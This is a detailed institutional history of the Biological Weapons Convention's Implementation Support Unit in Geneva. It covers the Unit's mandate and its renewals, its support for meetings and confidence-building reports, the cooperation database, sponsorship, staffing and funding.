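# The Implementation Support Unit of the Biological Weapons Convention: mandate, staff and leadership since 2007

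## What the Unit is and how its mandate has been renewed

The Implementation Support Unit (the Unit, or ISU) is the secretariat of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. It works in Geneva, inside the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, but the countries that have joined the Convention, called States Parties, pay for it and set its mandate. They created it in 2006 for a five-year term and renewed its mandate in 2011, 2016 and 2022. The current term ends in 2027.

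The Convention, the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. In September 2025 it had 189 States Parties and four further signatories, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025). Its first four articles commit the parties never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, to destroy any they hold or divert them to peaceful purposes, not to help anyone else obtain them, and to take the national measures the ban requires. Article X gives them the right to take part in exchanges of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology. The text does not explicitly forbid use, but the States Parties reaffirmed in 1996 that use violates the Convention, according to NTI, a US non-profit organization.

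The Convention's drafters did not provide for a secretariat. UN Geneva's *New Unit Created to Combat Biological Weapons* (2007), the press release for the Unit's launch, contrasted this with the rules on nuclear and chemical weapons, which are overseen by the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). States Parties review the Convention at Review Conferences about every five years, but Article XII provided only for the first, and they agreed to the rest later. The Convention's other machinery also came from later decisions. In 1986, for instance, the States Parties agreed to exchange yearly reports on laboratories, disease outbreaks and related matters, known as confidence-building measures (CBMs). For two decades the UN's disarmament department only forwarded these reports.

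*Background information document submitted by the Implementation Support Unit* (2018) traces an attempt, before the Unit existed, to add a legally binding protocol to the Convention. In 1991 the States Parties asked a group of government experts to look for ways of verifying compliance, and the group examined 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance to sampling inside facilities. A Special Conference in 1994 then set up the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding instrument. Its members negotiated over a "rolling text" of the protocol from July 1997, and in April 2001 the chair offered compromises on every outstanding point. Hart's *Biological arms control* recounts that the United States rejected the draft. The Ad Hoc Group met that July and August but could not finish the protocol or agree on a report of its work.

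The Fifth Review Conference broke off in December 2001 without a final report. When it resumed a year later, it settled for annual meetings on set topics, the first intersessional programme. The Unit grew out of the need for someone to prepare those meetings, rather than any plan for an inspectorate.

### The founding decision of 2006

At the Sixth Review Conference, the United States made allegations about Iran's compliance, which Iran's ambassador called baseless. But the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, reported that a consensus still emerged quickly in favour of a new round of annual meetings, with some kind of secretariat to support them and act as a clearinghouse.

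The Sixth BWC Review Conference gave the Unit three purposes: to provide administrative support to meetings, to support the "comprehensive implementation and universalization" of the Convention (universalization means bringing in the states that have not joined), and to support the exchange of confidence-building measures (CBMs). Its decision provided for three full-time staff within the UN's disarmament department in Geneva, funded by States Parties from 2007 to 2011.

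The mandate lists eleven tasks under two headings. Five are administrative: preparing meetings and their documents, helping States Parties communicate with one another, putting them in touch with scientists and non-governmental organizations, serving as a channel for information, and helping States Parties carry out the Conference's decisions. The other six concern confidence-building measures (CBMs), and include receiving and distributing the reports, running a secure website and compiling figures on participation. Many of the tasks carry qualifiers such as "upon request", "as appropriate" or "as agreed by the States Parties".

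The middle purpose, implementation and universalization, has no heading of its own. The last administrative task covers work on implementation. A separate decision further on covers universalization, and under it the Unit supports the chairs of the annual meetings, keeps a list of national contacts and collects information on states' progress toward ratification. UN Geneva's press release overstated the Unit's role when it described a mandate to persuade the remaining states to join. The Conference gave that task to the States Parties and their chairs, with the Unit supporting them.

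After the eleven tasks comes the sentence that fixes the Unit's character: "The Unit's mandate will be limited to the above-mentioned tasks."

Under this text, the Unit may not judge whether a state has broken the Convention, verify what a state declares or investigate a suspected attack, because the list of its tasks is closed and includes none of these. The same Conference placed those functions elsewhere. A State Party concerned about another should consult it under Article V, either directly or through a consultative meeting. If it believes a breach has occurred, it may complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Council may then start an investigation, or ask the UN Secretary-General to look into an alleged use of biological weapons under guidelines the General Assembly has endorsed. No State Party had invoked Article VI by 2006. States Parties also kept the right to consider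 a case jointly.

The Convention has no formal verification regime, so no one verifies compliance in the strict sense. The Unit's nearest equivalent is its figures on CBMs, which count the states that have reported but do not test whether the reports are true. The Unit may not pass a state's report on to others without that state's express permission. Its background papers for Review Conferences are similarly restrained. The 2022 paper on compliance, for example, was a compilation of States Parties' own submissions.

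Legally, the Unit is an office within the UN secretariat, created by a conference decision rather than by the treaty itself. The UN recruits its staff, and the General Assembly regularly asks the Secretary-General to provide the services that Review Conference decisions require. The Unit's mandate is vulnerable because each term ends on a fixed date and the States Parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can prevent a renewal.

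### The renewals of 2011, 2016 and 2022

| Decision | Period | Main additions to the Unit's work | Posts | Report and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth Review Conference, 2006 | 2007–2011 | The original tasks | Three | "Concise" annual report; review in 2011 |
| Seventh, 2011 | 2012–2016 | Cooperation database; sponsorship programme; collating reports on Article X | Three | "Concise" annual report; review in 2016 |
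| Eighth, 2016 | 2017–2021 | Improving the database | Three | Annual report |
| Ninth, 2022 | 2023–2027 | Servicing the Working Group | Four, the new one only until 2027 | Annual report; evaluation at the Tenth Review Conference |

The States Parties renewed the mandate in 2011 and again in 2022 *mutatis mutandis* ("with the necessary changes"), meaning that the old terms continue with dates and conference names updated where needed. The renewals carry over the original tasks and, on the natural reading, the sentence that limits the Unit to those tasks, although they neither repeat nor repeal that sentence. Both times, the States Parties also required that any voluntary contributions to the Unit go "exclusively" to its mandated tasks, which would make little sense if the list of tasks had become open-ended.

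The Unit's work can grow somewhat without a change to its mandate, because one of its original tasks is to help carry out Review Conference decisions, and each new decision can bring new work. The Seventh BWC Review Conference restated this task for its own decisions in 2011. It also established a cooperation database, in which the Unit stores requests for and offers of assistance under Article X, and a sponsorship programme, which uses donors' money to bring delegates from developing states to meetings. States Parties match the requests with the offers and make their own arrangements, and the Unit records the result.

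The Unit's workload grew, but its staff did not. *BTWC 8th RevCon Final Document*, a post on the chemical and biological disarmament blog *The Trench* by a participant in four Review Conferences, attributes this to Spain, which vetoed an expansion of the Unit in the last two hours of the 2011 conference, although the European Union had agreed to support one. The post calls the veto "still incomprehensible". This is one participant's account and does not include Spain's reasons.

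In 2016 the Unit's existence was at stake. Iran wanted negotiations on compliance measures that would build partly on the Ad Hoc Group's work, and it refused to support another intersessional programme without them. According to Hart, it also pressed for meetings closed to non-governmental organizations, observer agencies and certain states. Hopes of a compromise rose around midday on the final day but had collapsed by four in the afternoon, when, according to The Trench, "even the continued existence of the ISU was in doubt". The Unit was in danger because it was part of a package that was failing, and nothing in that account suggests that anyone was unhappy with its work.

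The States Parties renewed the Unit's mandate for 2017 to 2021, kept the sponsorship programme and asked the Unit to make the database more user-friendly and comprehensive. The expert meetings ended, and the annual meetings continued without a substantive programme until the States Parties agreed on one in December 2017. Hart adds that the renewal held "unless later decided otherwise". He also writes that the conference could not agree on a final declaration. This is wrong, because the 2022 conference quoted paragraph 77 of the declaration adopted in 2016.

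#### The gap of 2022

The 2016 mandate ran to the end of 2021 because everyone expected the Ninth Review Conference to meet by then. The pandemic pushed the conference first to August 2022 and then to 28 November. A few weeks before the mandate was due to expire, *Preparatory arrangements for the Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2021), a report from a network of civil society groups called the BioWeapons Prevention Project, pointed out that without a decision the Unit would cease to exist at the end of the year, and that it was unclear who would then organize the conference that could renew it. Richard Guthrie, who writes the project's reports from BWC meetings, thought that the conference's Preparatory Committee could extend the mandate and that nobody was likely to object.

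The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The extra day of the Meeting of States Parties and some reflections* (2021) describes how the annual Meeting of States Parties overran into 26 November 2021, the day set aside for the Preparatory Committee, and displaced the Committee's meeting entirely. The Meeting of States Parties agreed, exceptionally and without setting a precedent, on a set of "technical adjustments". The Ninth BWC Review Conference's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) quotes only the first of them, the new conference date. An extension of the Unit's mandate was very probably among the rest, because the Unit's chief and staff served the preparatory meetings of December 2021 and April 2022 in their usual capacities, and the next renewal starts in 2023, which implies that 2022 was already covered.

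The Unit's present mandate ends in 2027, and the Tenth Review Conference has to meet "not later than 2027". If the conference is postponed beyond that year, the Unit would again face the end of its mandate before a review conference could renew it, as it did in November 2021.

#### The decision of 2022

On its last day, the Ninth Review Conference failed to agree on a final declaration, the part of the outcome that reviews the Convention article by article. In the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), Guthrie described what the conference did adopt as "consensus by deletion" and "consensus by deferral", because delegates struck out many substantive elements and put off key decisions to a new working group.

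The Unit fared better than most subjects at the Ninth Review Conference. The States Parties recorded that it had "successfully discharged its mandate", renewed it for 2023 to 2027 and added a fourth post. The post is "only" for those five years and is "without prejudice" to the founding decision of 2006, so it can't be cited as proof that the Unit has permanently grown. The Unit must send all States Parties an annual written report, which the mandate no longer describes as "concise". The Tenth Review Conference is to evaluate the Unit's performance and review its mandate.

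### The Working Group

The deferred questions went to the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, which is open to all States Parties. It aims to develop specific and effective measures, "including possible legally-binding measures", and recommend them to the States Parties. *Potential Outcomes 9th BWC RevCon* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, had set out three possible results for the conference: more of the same meetings, a new work programme to explore improvements, or a mandate to negotiate. The Working Group fits the second description, but its work could lead to negotiations.

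The Working Group covers seven topics: cooperation under Article X, scientific and technological developments, confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, assistance to states under attack, and organizational, institutional and financial arrangements. The last topic includes the Unit's future, including proposals for a standing mandate. The Working Group must also recommend how to set up two new mechanisms, one for cooperation and one for reviewing science. The Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate remains formally unchanged, so supporters of the old protocol talks gave up nothing by agreeing to the Working Group.

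The Working Group can only make recommendations, and it must agree on them by consensus. Its report goes to the Tenth Review Conference, or to an earlier Special Conference if States Parties request one. The group has fifteen days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, which the Unit services. The Ninth Review Conference urged it to finish its work, preferably before the end of 2025.

The working group had not finished its draft when its seventh session closed on 12 December 2025. Delegates had just reached page 21 of the chair's 29-page text, and about half of the text was marked green as agreed, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). They spent much of the last day on the committee that would steer the cooperation mechanism. Guthrie singled out Iran for repeatedly reopening points on which it had found no support. Three more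 sessions were scheduled for 2026, the last of them on 7–11 December.

### Annual reports without a discussion

The States Parties are supposed to oversee the Unit in two stages. The annual Meeting of States Parties considers the Unit's report, though this stage has not worked since 2022, and the Review Conference evaluates the Unit at the end of its term.

The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Report of the Meeting of States Parties* (2017) records that in December 2017 the chair drew delegates' attention to the Unit's report on the first day, and the meeting adopted its programme of work and rules of procedure. Delegates then considered the Unit's report and expressed satisfaction with it. In December 2025 the chair, Clare Walsh of Australia, again drew attention to the Unit's report on the first day. Delegates adopted the agenda but could not agree on the programme of work or the rules of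 procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). They set the dates for 2026 and closed the meeting that day, although it had been scheduled for three days.

According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, Russia objects to how observers might take part in the annual meetings and has therefore blocked the adoption of the rules of procedure. Without rules, a meeting cannot discuss substantive issues. At the 2022 Review Conference, four states not party to the convention and twelve organizations, including the European Union, NATO and the World Health Organization, received observer status under Rule 44, which governs who may attend besides the States Parties. The 2025 report records only that Israel and six organizations "applied" for that status.

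The main reply to Russia is that the rules put to the 2025 meeting were those the Review Conference had adopted in 2022, with Russia taking part. The States Parties had also borrowed the most recent Review Conference's rules in 2017. However, each Meeting of States Parties has to adopt its rules anew, and because decisions require consensus, any party can withhold agreement. The 2022 decision applies the conference's rules directly to the Working Group but has no such clause for the annual meetings, which is probably why the Working Group has been able to negotiate for years while the annual meetings have stalled.

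Other governments' answers are harder to trace. States Parties submitted 44 working papers in December 2025, perhaps in place of speeches, including one from Ireland on behalf of fifty states and one from Russia on behalf of eighteen. The meeting's report lists the papers only by sponsor, so it does not show which ones deal with observers. Guthrie thought that a finished Working Group report would have put considerable pressure on everyone to hold a proper meeting, and that this pressure disappeared once the talks continued into 2026.

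The Unit still writes its report every year, and any State Party can read it, but governments no longer have an occasion to question it together. The BioWeapons Prevention Project says the budget and the progress of universalization have not been properly discussed since 2022 either. The Review Conference's evaluation of the Unit is a poor substitute. In both 2011 and 2022, its published assessment of five or more years of work amounted to the same few words saying that the Unit had successfully discharged its mandate. In 2016, the renewal nearly failed for reasons unrelated to the Unit's performance. The last annual meeting of the current programme is due on 14–16 December 2026. If it too stays procedural, the Tenth Review Conference will evaluate the Unit without the States Parties having properly discussed any of its reports from this term.

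## What the Unit does

Governments no longer discuss the Unit's annual reports together, but anyone can follow much of the work reported in them, because it takes place in public meetings or produces figures that the Unit publishes. The Unit has more influence over the results of some duties than others. Its staff handle the paperwork of a meeting largely by themselves, but each government decides whether its state joins the Convention.

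### Meetings

Daniel Feakes, the Unit's chief, serves as secretary of the Convention's meetings, and his colleagues serve as the secretariat. At a Review Conference his title is Secretary-General. In 2022 the Preparatory Committee invited the UN Secretary-General to nominate someone for that role, and the Ninth Review Conference confirmed his choice of Feakes. The job is administrative, and a diplomat from one of the States Parties presides. In 2022 that was Leonardo Bencini of Italy.

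The Unit starts its work on a conference by preparing background papers. For the 2022 conference, the Preparatory Committee ordered nine. The Unit had to compile four of them, on compliance, help for states under attack, Article X and new science, from information submitted by States Parties. The other five covered matters of record, such as the Convention's finances and the agreements reached at earlier conferences. The Unit also writes papers for the Working Group. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, it prepared one on assistance, response and preparedness before the August 2024 session.

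During a meeting, the Unit has to keep everyone working from the same text. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), CBW Events' collection of Guthrie's daily reports for the BioWeapons Prevention Project, follows one example, the draft of the group's final report, through the session of 17–21 August 2026. Green marks text that delegates have agreed in a formal meeting, and yellow marks text agreed only in informal consultations. All other text is still open, with square brackets around proposals on which delegations disagree. Whenever delegates settled a passage, the draft needed a new version, ideally before the next morning.

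| Version | When delegates had it | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rev.1 | About ten days before the session | A good deal of new yellow text |
| Rev.2 | Night of Monday 17 August | Delegates had turned most of the yellow paragraphs green |
| Rev.3 | Night of Tuesday 18 August | Edits to the two proposed mechanisms, on cooperation and on science |
| Rev.4 | Morning of Thursday 20 August | Agreement on how often the science mechanism would report |
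| Rev.5 | Night of Thursday 20 August | Agreement on temporary scientific working groups |
| Rev.6 | Morning of Friday 21 August | A further update for the last day |
| Rev.7 | Thursday 27 August | All the session's edits, including Friday's agreement on CBMs |

The Unit told delegates when to expect the next draft, posted the drafts on the session's website and sent out the final version after delegates had left. Printed copies were available in the room each morning. One delegate suggested supplying the Unit with paper in several colours so that people could tell the versions apart.

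Diplomats did the negotiating. The chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, chose the topics for discussion and set aside the most divisive ones, including the role of consensus in the new bodies. Diplomats from seven states led small groups on particular problems and brought any agreed wording back to the full meeting. Good paperwork could not help on the first day, when delegations declined to confirm several passages they had accepted informally. Meyer adjourned early and told them to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious.

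On Tuesday morning Meyer reported that 90.6 per cent of the text was green. After the session the Unit calculated that 93.5 per cent was green or yellow. Comparing the two figures does not show the week's progress, because the second includes text with only informal agreement. Both figures also measure length, and the passages still open were the hardest. Even the green text is provisional, since any delegation may go back on it if the whole report fails.

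The Unit's older papers can also be useful during meetings. On the Tuesday, delegates were unsure whether "biannually", the word the 2011 Review Conference had used for reports on Article X, meant twice a year or every two years. People who had attended that conference remembered that it meant every two years. A 2018 document by the Unit recorded that states had in practice reported every two years, and the other five language versions of the decision supported this reading.

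### Confidence-building measures

The Unit sends States Parties notices about their annual reports, which are due on 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. In each country, an official known as the national contact point gathers the information from ministries and laboratories. The report has six forms, which cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, publication of research, legislation, past weapons or defence programmes, and vaccine plants. The government then decides whether to make its report public or restrict it to States Parties. As of August 2025, about 65 per cent of that year's reports were restricted.

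Feakes described the Unit's part in this to the Working Group that month, in a briefing recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Measures on confidence-building and transparency* (2025). The Unit opened its first electronic platform for the reports in 2018 and replaced it in March 2024. The new platform holds every report since 1987, more than 2,300 of them, and offers search and machine translation between the six UN languages. By August 2025 it had more than 440 registered users from 126 States Parties, but only 30 of the 102 reports received by then had been submitted through it. Most of the rest arrived by email.

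#### How many states report

The number of reports reached a small peak in 2016, fell in 2017 and has risen since, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). It first passed 100 in 2023, with 106, and reached a record 113 in 2024.

The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025), a background document dated 12 September 2025, wrongly attributes the record 113 reports to "activities in 2024". They cover activities in 2023. Feakes had told the Working Group a month before the document's date that the 113 reports arrived in 2024, and CBW Events gives the same year. Under the rule in the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit*, reports on 2023 were due by 15 April 2024. Reports on 2024 were due in April 2025, and the background document's next sentence puts the number received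 in 2025 at 108 so far and predicts a new record.

With 187 parties at the end of 2024, a record year still meant that about two in five sent nothing. Other figures in Feakes's briefing are more encouraging:

| | 2020 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| States that reported by the 15 April deadline | 39 | 67 |
| States reporting for the first time that year | 1 | 9 |
| States Parties that had never reported | 62 | 35 |

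Feakes attributed the rise to growing interest among governments and to the Unit's outreach, most of which donors fund. Between 2022 and August 2025, the Unit held 55 training events on CBMs, with 1,888 participants from 145 States Parties and one state outside the Convention. It also runs online briefings, comments on drafts and brings in officials from countries that already report. In a submission to a Security Council committee, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2024) said that workshops tailored to a country or region, and advice from experts in the same region, were particularly effective.

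The outreach probably helped, especially in reducing the number of states that had never reported, but it is hard to say how much. Reporting was already increasing before this run of training began in 2022, and the governments that ask for training are presumably also the ones most willing to report. Japan has meanwhile promoted a step-by-step approach, in which a state at first submits only the forms for which it has the information. This brings in new countries, but it also means that a simple count of reports gives partial and full ones equal weight.

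Few governments seem to read each other's reports. The Unit polled about 60 participants at a workshop for contact points in Geneva in late 2024. Twenty-nine per cent said they never looked at other states' reports, 30 per cent hardly ever did, and only 7 per cent did regularly. Feakes warned that the group was not strictly representative, though people who travel to Geneva for such a workshop are likely to be more interested than most. About 77 per cent thought a collective discussion of the reports would be worthwhile.

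The same poll helps explain why the Unit keeps having to train people. The largest group, 42 per cent, had worked on the reports for only one or two years, and almost half said they needed guidance or significant help. Many contact points also told the Unit that they had no legal authority to demand information from other ministries, a problem only their own governments can fix.

### Universalization

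In 2022 the States Parties kept the division of labour from 2006. They and the chair of their annual meeting try to persuade other states to join the Convention, while the Unit supports the chair and tracks progress. At a government's request, the Unit can also help with a national event for officials and members of parliament.

The Unit counts 189 parties to the Convention. Nine have joined since 2017, and the four most recent are island states. Tuvalu deposited its instrument of accession on 28 June 2024 and Micronesia on 12 July, becoming the 186th and 187th parties, according to CBW Events (2024). Comoros followed on 14 February 2025, and Kiribati later became the 189th. The UN's figure of 189 is better than the 190 that SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives after the last two accessions, because the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs counted 187 parties at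 the end of 2024 and only two more joined.

The Unit has certainly kept the records and supported the chairs, but it is much harder to say whether an accession would have happened without it. Namibia attended the Convention's meetings as an observer in 2021 and Comoros did so in 2022, in both cases before joining. Attendance may have helped persuade them, or they may have attended because they already meant to join. Comoros held a national workshop on the Convention in July 2025, as part of a wider UN project in Africa, but this was five months after its accession, so it could only have helped the country carry out its new obligations.

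The Unit's practical help plausibly matters most to small administrations with few officials available to work on a treaty. It is unlikely to persuade Egypt, Israel or Syria to join, since all three have attended meetings for years without becoming parties and almost certainly have the information they need. States also continued to join while the annual meetings were deadlocked. The chair still circulated a report on universalization in December 2025, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties.

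### The cooperation database

The database dates from 2011 and contains voluntary offers and requests, which may concern equipment, materials or scientific information. The public can see the offers, but only States Parties can see the requests, partly because a request may reveal a weakness in a country's defences against disease.

A match begins when a government finds an entry that suits it. In August 2025, for example, a government seeking help with CBMs could choose among offers from Cuba, the United Kingdom and the United States. If asked, the Unit passes information between the two sides, which then make their own arrangements. Once a year, it reports the offers, requests and matches to all States Parties.

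In 2024 the database held 76 requests but only 30 offers, and the two often do not match. Requests tend to concern equipment, technology and general capacity in biology, while offers more often concern carrying out the Convention's own obligations, such as drafting laws. Many requests are also too vague for a donor to act on. A government may want to strengthen its national measures but not know where to begin, or may prefer not to describe its gaps to 188 other states.

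A number of delegations consider the database underused, according to CBW Events' *International cooperation and assistance at WG6* (2025). Diplomats, officials and independent experts interviewed between June 2024 and January 2025 could not name a successful partnership that had come from it. Some of them described another route that seems to work, in which a government approaches the Unit directly and the Unit looks for a suitable offer and puts the two sides in touch. Because these contacts bypass the database, its records understate the Unit's work as a go-between and give the States Parties little evidence for judging whether the database is worth keeping in its present form.

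The Unit also receives requests concerning biological weapons from the Security Council committee for resolution 1540, which has forwarded them since 2021. The resolution obliges all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. In October 2024 the Unit reported that it had answered every forwarded request with an offer of support, but it did not say how many there had been or how many had led to a project.

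### The sponsorship programme

The sponsorship programme dates from 2011 and covers travel, accommodation and a daily allowance. The Unit administers it in consultation with the chair and vice-chairs of the annual meeting. Priority goes to States Parties that have never taken part or cannot regularly send experts from their capitals. If money remains, the programme may also sponsor people from states outside the Convention, in the hope that those states will join.

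The programme supported 33 experts from developing States Parties at the August 2026 session. For comparison, 111 States Parties attended the August 2024 session. The donors were Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

An extra person can help a small delegation considerably. In August 2026 five of the small groups met in private at the same time, and some delegations told Guthrie privately that they could not follow everything. Several had only one person available most of the time. A sponsored expert from the capital may also know the laboratories and laws under discussion better than a Geneva diplomat who covers several treaties. The programme helps such experts attend, but their governments decide whom to send and what they may say.

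The sponsorship programme accepts money from the European Union, which isn't a State Party. During the same week, delegates argued over whether a proposed trust fund for cooperation could also accept money from donors outside the Convention. The United States resisted the idea, while the Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not.

### Science and technology

The Convention has no standing scientific body, and the Unit does not produce its own scientific assessments. Its 2022 paper on new science and technology was one of four that it had to compile from governments' submissions, so the paper contains only what States Parties chose to report. The Unit can bring scientists and diplomats together, in line with its original task of connecting States Parties with experts.

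On 20 and 21 August 2026, the Unit and UNIDIR held two discussions alongside the Working Group's session. According to UNIDIR (2026), the first was about how to design a permanent scientific advisory mechanism. Speakers drew on the example of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, whose 25 members serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. They thought that recording disagreements openly in a final report could be more useful than forcing a common view. They also agreed that a mechanism for the BWC should only advise, leaving decisions to the States Parties.

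The other discussion was about tools that governments might use now, without waiting for a verification system. The World Health Organization has a self-assessment tool that gives a country a risk score and a list of priorities. VERTIC, a London organization that works on verifying treaties, and King's College London had borrowed a method from nuclear safeguards. They mapped the steps by which a state might acquire a biological weapon, listed the observable signs at each step and asked which monitoring measures would detect them. They tested the existing CBMs this way and found practical gaps.

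Artificial intelligence came up as both a risk and a possible help. RAND, a US research organization, presented a scale for grading the risks of AI-based biological tools such as protein-design programs, meant to identify the dangerous ones early without restricting the rest. Researchers in Hamburg are in the early stages of training a model to detect when someone has swapped the bacterial strain in an industrial process for one that makes a harmful agent. Opening the Working Group's session that week, Meyer had also mentioned recent reports of AI-designed viruses unlike any seen in nature.

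The timing was convenient, since delegates were negotiating the science mechanism that same week. They settled its reporting schedule on Wednesday, before the discussions began, and the composition of its smaller committee on Friday. Neither account connects that progress with the discussions, and the Pakistani diplomat leading the small group on science had been working on the text since midweek.

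## Staff size, leadership and funding

The Unit has four posts, but more than four people work in it, so counting the names in meeting reports gives a higher figure. A post is a staff position that a Review Conference has approved and that States Parties fund through assessed contributions, their obligatory shares of the Convention's costs. It exists even when vacant. Other people may work on donor-funded projects, as consultants for particular tasks, or as interns. They do not hold posts, but they can make a large difference to what the Unit gets done.

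By this definition, the Unit had three posts from 2007 to 2022 and has had four since 2023. The fourth post ends with the current mandate in 2027 unless the States Parties decide otherwise. The States Parties set the number of posts, and the UN chooses the staff. The Ninth BWC Review Conference asked the UN to look for efficiency, competence and integrity, to recruit from as many parts of the world as possible, and to keep a gender balance.

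### Two staff lists

The reports of the Convention's meetings list everyone who served in the secretariat. Two of these lists, three years apart, show how much the number of people can differ from the number of posts.

| Person | Review Conference, 2022 (three posts) | Meeting of States Parties, 2025 (four posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Feakes | Chief, ISU | Chief, ISU |
| Hermann Lampalzer | Deputy Chief, ISU | Political Affairs Officer, ISU |
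| Ngoc Phuong van der Blij | Political Affairs Officer, ISU | – |
| Oscar Meless | – | Political Affairs Officer, ISU |
| Clarissa Rios Rojas | – | Political Affairs Officer, ISU |
| Wenjie Wang | Administrative Assistant | Associate Political Affairs Officer, ISU |
| María José Orellana Alfaro | Documents Management Assistant | – |
| Mariia Koroleva | Consultant | – |
| Interns | Four | One, ISU |

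The official list of the 2022 secretariat has ten people, three of them with the Unit's name beside their titles. Feakes, Lampalzer and van der Blij may well have held the three posts. But the list does not cover pay, and people used the Unit's name loosely. Guthrie's daily reports, collected in CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022), describe Barbara Hemmerle as being from the Unit, but the official list has her as an intern, with no mention of the Unit beside her name.

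The list from the BWC Meeting of States Parties in December 2025 includes five staff and one intern under the Unit's name. The Unit has four full-time posts, so unless two of the five staff shared a post, at least one was paid from another source. The list does not show which one, and job titles do not settle it. Wang's new title, for example, could reflect a move into an approved post or a different job on project money. The Unit's annual reports are the place to check, because the States Parties require the Unit to give details there of any voluntary contributions it receives. It is safest to describe the Unit in late 2025 as having four posts and five staff.

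The lists also do not show which person, if any, holds the post created in 2022. Rios Rojas does some of the work expected of a science officer. In August 2026 she spoke at a simulation for diplomats about an outbreak involving artificial intelligence, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The European Union pays for that series of events, but this does not show who pays her salary.

### How four new posts became one

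Spain reportedly vetoed a larger Unit in 2011, and supporters of expansion tried again in 2022. In the opening debate, delegations called for a science officer and a cooperation officer, and acknowledged that both would cost money. Almost every statement that touched on science favoured some kind of regular review of new developments, which would need staff support. Some delegates pointed out that the Unit had too few staff to maintain the cooperation database properly, and that a cooperation officer could help governments write more detailed offers and requests.

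Some states also wanted to give the Unit an open-ended mandate, so that it would not need renewal every five years. Others blocked this on 8 December, arguing that the Unit should be replaced when the States Parties adopted a legally binding measure to strengthen the Convention. CBW Events does not name the states that objected. Their objection concerned the Unit's permanence rather than its size, but it may help explain why the post that the conference did create has an end date.

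The number of proposed new posts then fell from four to one in less than a week. On the night of Sunday 11 December, delegates received a draft with four: an international cooperation officer, a science officer, an officer for assistance to states under attack, and an administrative assistant. The draft also gave the Unit more tasks, including running a second database and managing a trust fund for cooperation. By Wednesday morning only the cooperation and science officers remained. Both were still in the draft issued at 5.30 on Thursday afternoon, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's daily report *A revised draft final document and late-night consultations* (2022). The text that the conference adopted on Friday evening included one new post and did not specify its function.

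There is no good basis for saying who had the second post removed. Iran is the obvious candidate because on Wednesday it had rejected most of the substantive part of the package. According to Guthrie's daily report for that day, the delegation immediately cited sanctions as the reason. However, both posts remained in the draft for at least a day after Iran's statement. The second was removed during private consultations, which moved to a smaller room with far fewer people at 11:10 p.m. on Thursday. Guthrie blamed "just a few delegations" for weakening the drafts all week, but he did not link any of them to this cut.

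The missing job title is easier to explain, though this explanation is also partly inference. The two officers would have supported new bodies for science and cooperation, but the conference left the design of both bodies to the Working Group. Delegations had also argued over whether the package favoured science or cooperation, so assigning the only new post to either would have upset some of them. The adopted text justifies the post only by the services the Unit would have to provide between Review Conferences.

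Money probably mattered less, at least to most governments. Feakes told the conference on Thursday that two-thirds of the States Parties paid under $1,000 a year towards the Convention. The next day the Unit estimated that a state paying $7,000 would pay roughly $8,000 in the following year under the new programme. That increase, about a seventh, covered the meetings as well as the post. The same proportional increase would be less than $150 for a state paying under $1,000. The remaining third paid more, a few of them far more, so they had more reason to ask what each addition would cost.

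### The chief

Richard Lennane was the Unit's first head. Feakes was in charge by December 2017, when he presented the Unit's report to the annual meeting, and the 2025 list still gives his title as chief. UNODA lists him as secretary and Lampalzer as deputy secretary for the August 2026 session of the Working Group, but does not give their titles in the Unit. Feakes was almost certainly still chief then, because the Unit's chief has regularly served as secretary of the Convention's meetings.

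A chief can influence decisions by working out what they would cost, because delegates choosing between two drafts late at night depend heavily on such figures. At the 2017 meeting, which had to agree on a new programme after the previous year's failure, delegations asked for the cost of the various options. Feakes gave them a presentation the next day, according to BWPP. He did much the same in 2022, when the Unit had already prepared a paper with sample costs for different meeting lengths and staff numbers.

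The States Parties decide how many posts the unit has, so a chief who thinks four are too few cannot add a fifth. The chief can divide the work among existing staff and use voluntary contributions for tasks already in the mandate.

### Assessed contributions and arrears

According to UNODA's *Financial Matters*, the Convention receives no money from the UN's regular budget. The States Parties share the costs using the UN scale of assessments, which sets each country's share of the UN's expenses, adjusted for differences between the Convention's membership and the UN's. A paper that the UN prepared for the 2011 Review Conference explains that the States Parties approve a cost estimate and a formula for sharing it, the UN sends each of them a notice, and they are supposed to pay as soon as it arrives. After the meetings, the UN works out the actual cost and adjusts the contributions.

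The timing of payments is a weak point, because UN financial rules introduced by 2016 require the money to be available before a meeting can take place. Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017) describes how this threatened the December 2016 Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. A few weeks before the conference, people despaired of holding it at all, and the convention's support unit had to organize two informal briefings on the problem. The convention later lost that unit for financial reasons. The BWC's Unit depends on the same kind of funding, so it realistically faced the same risk.

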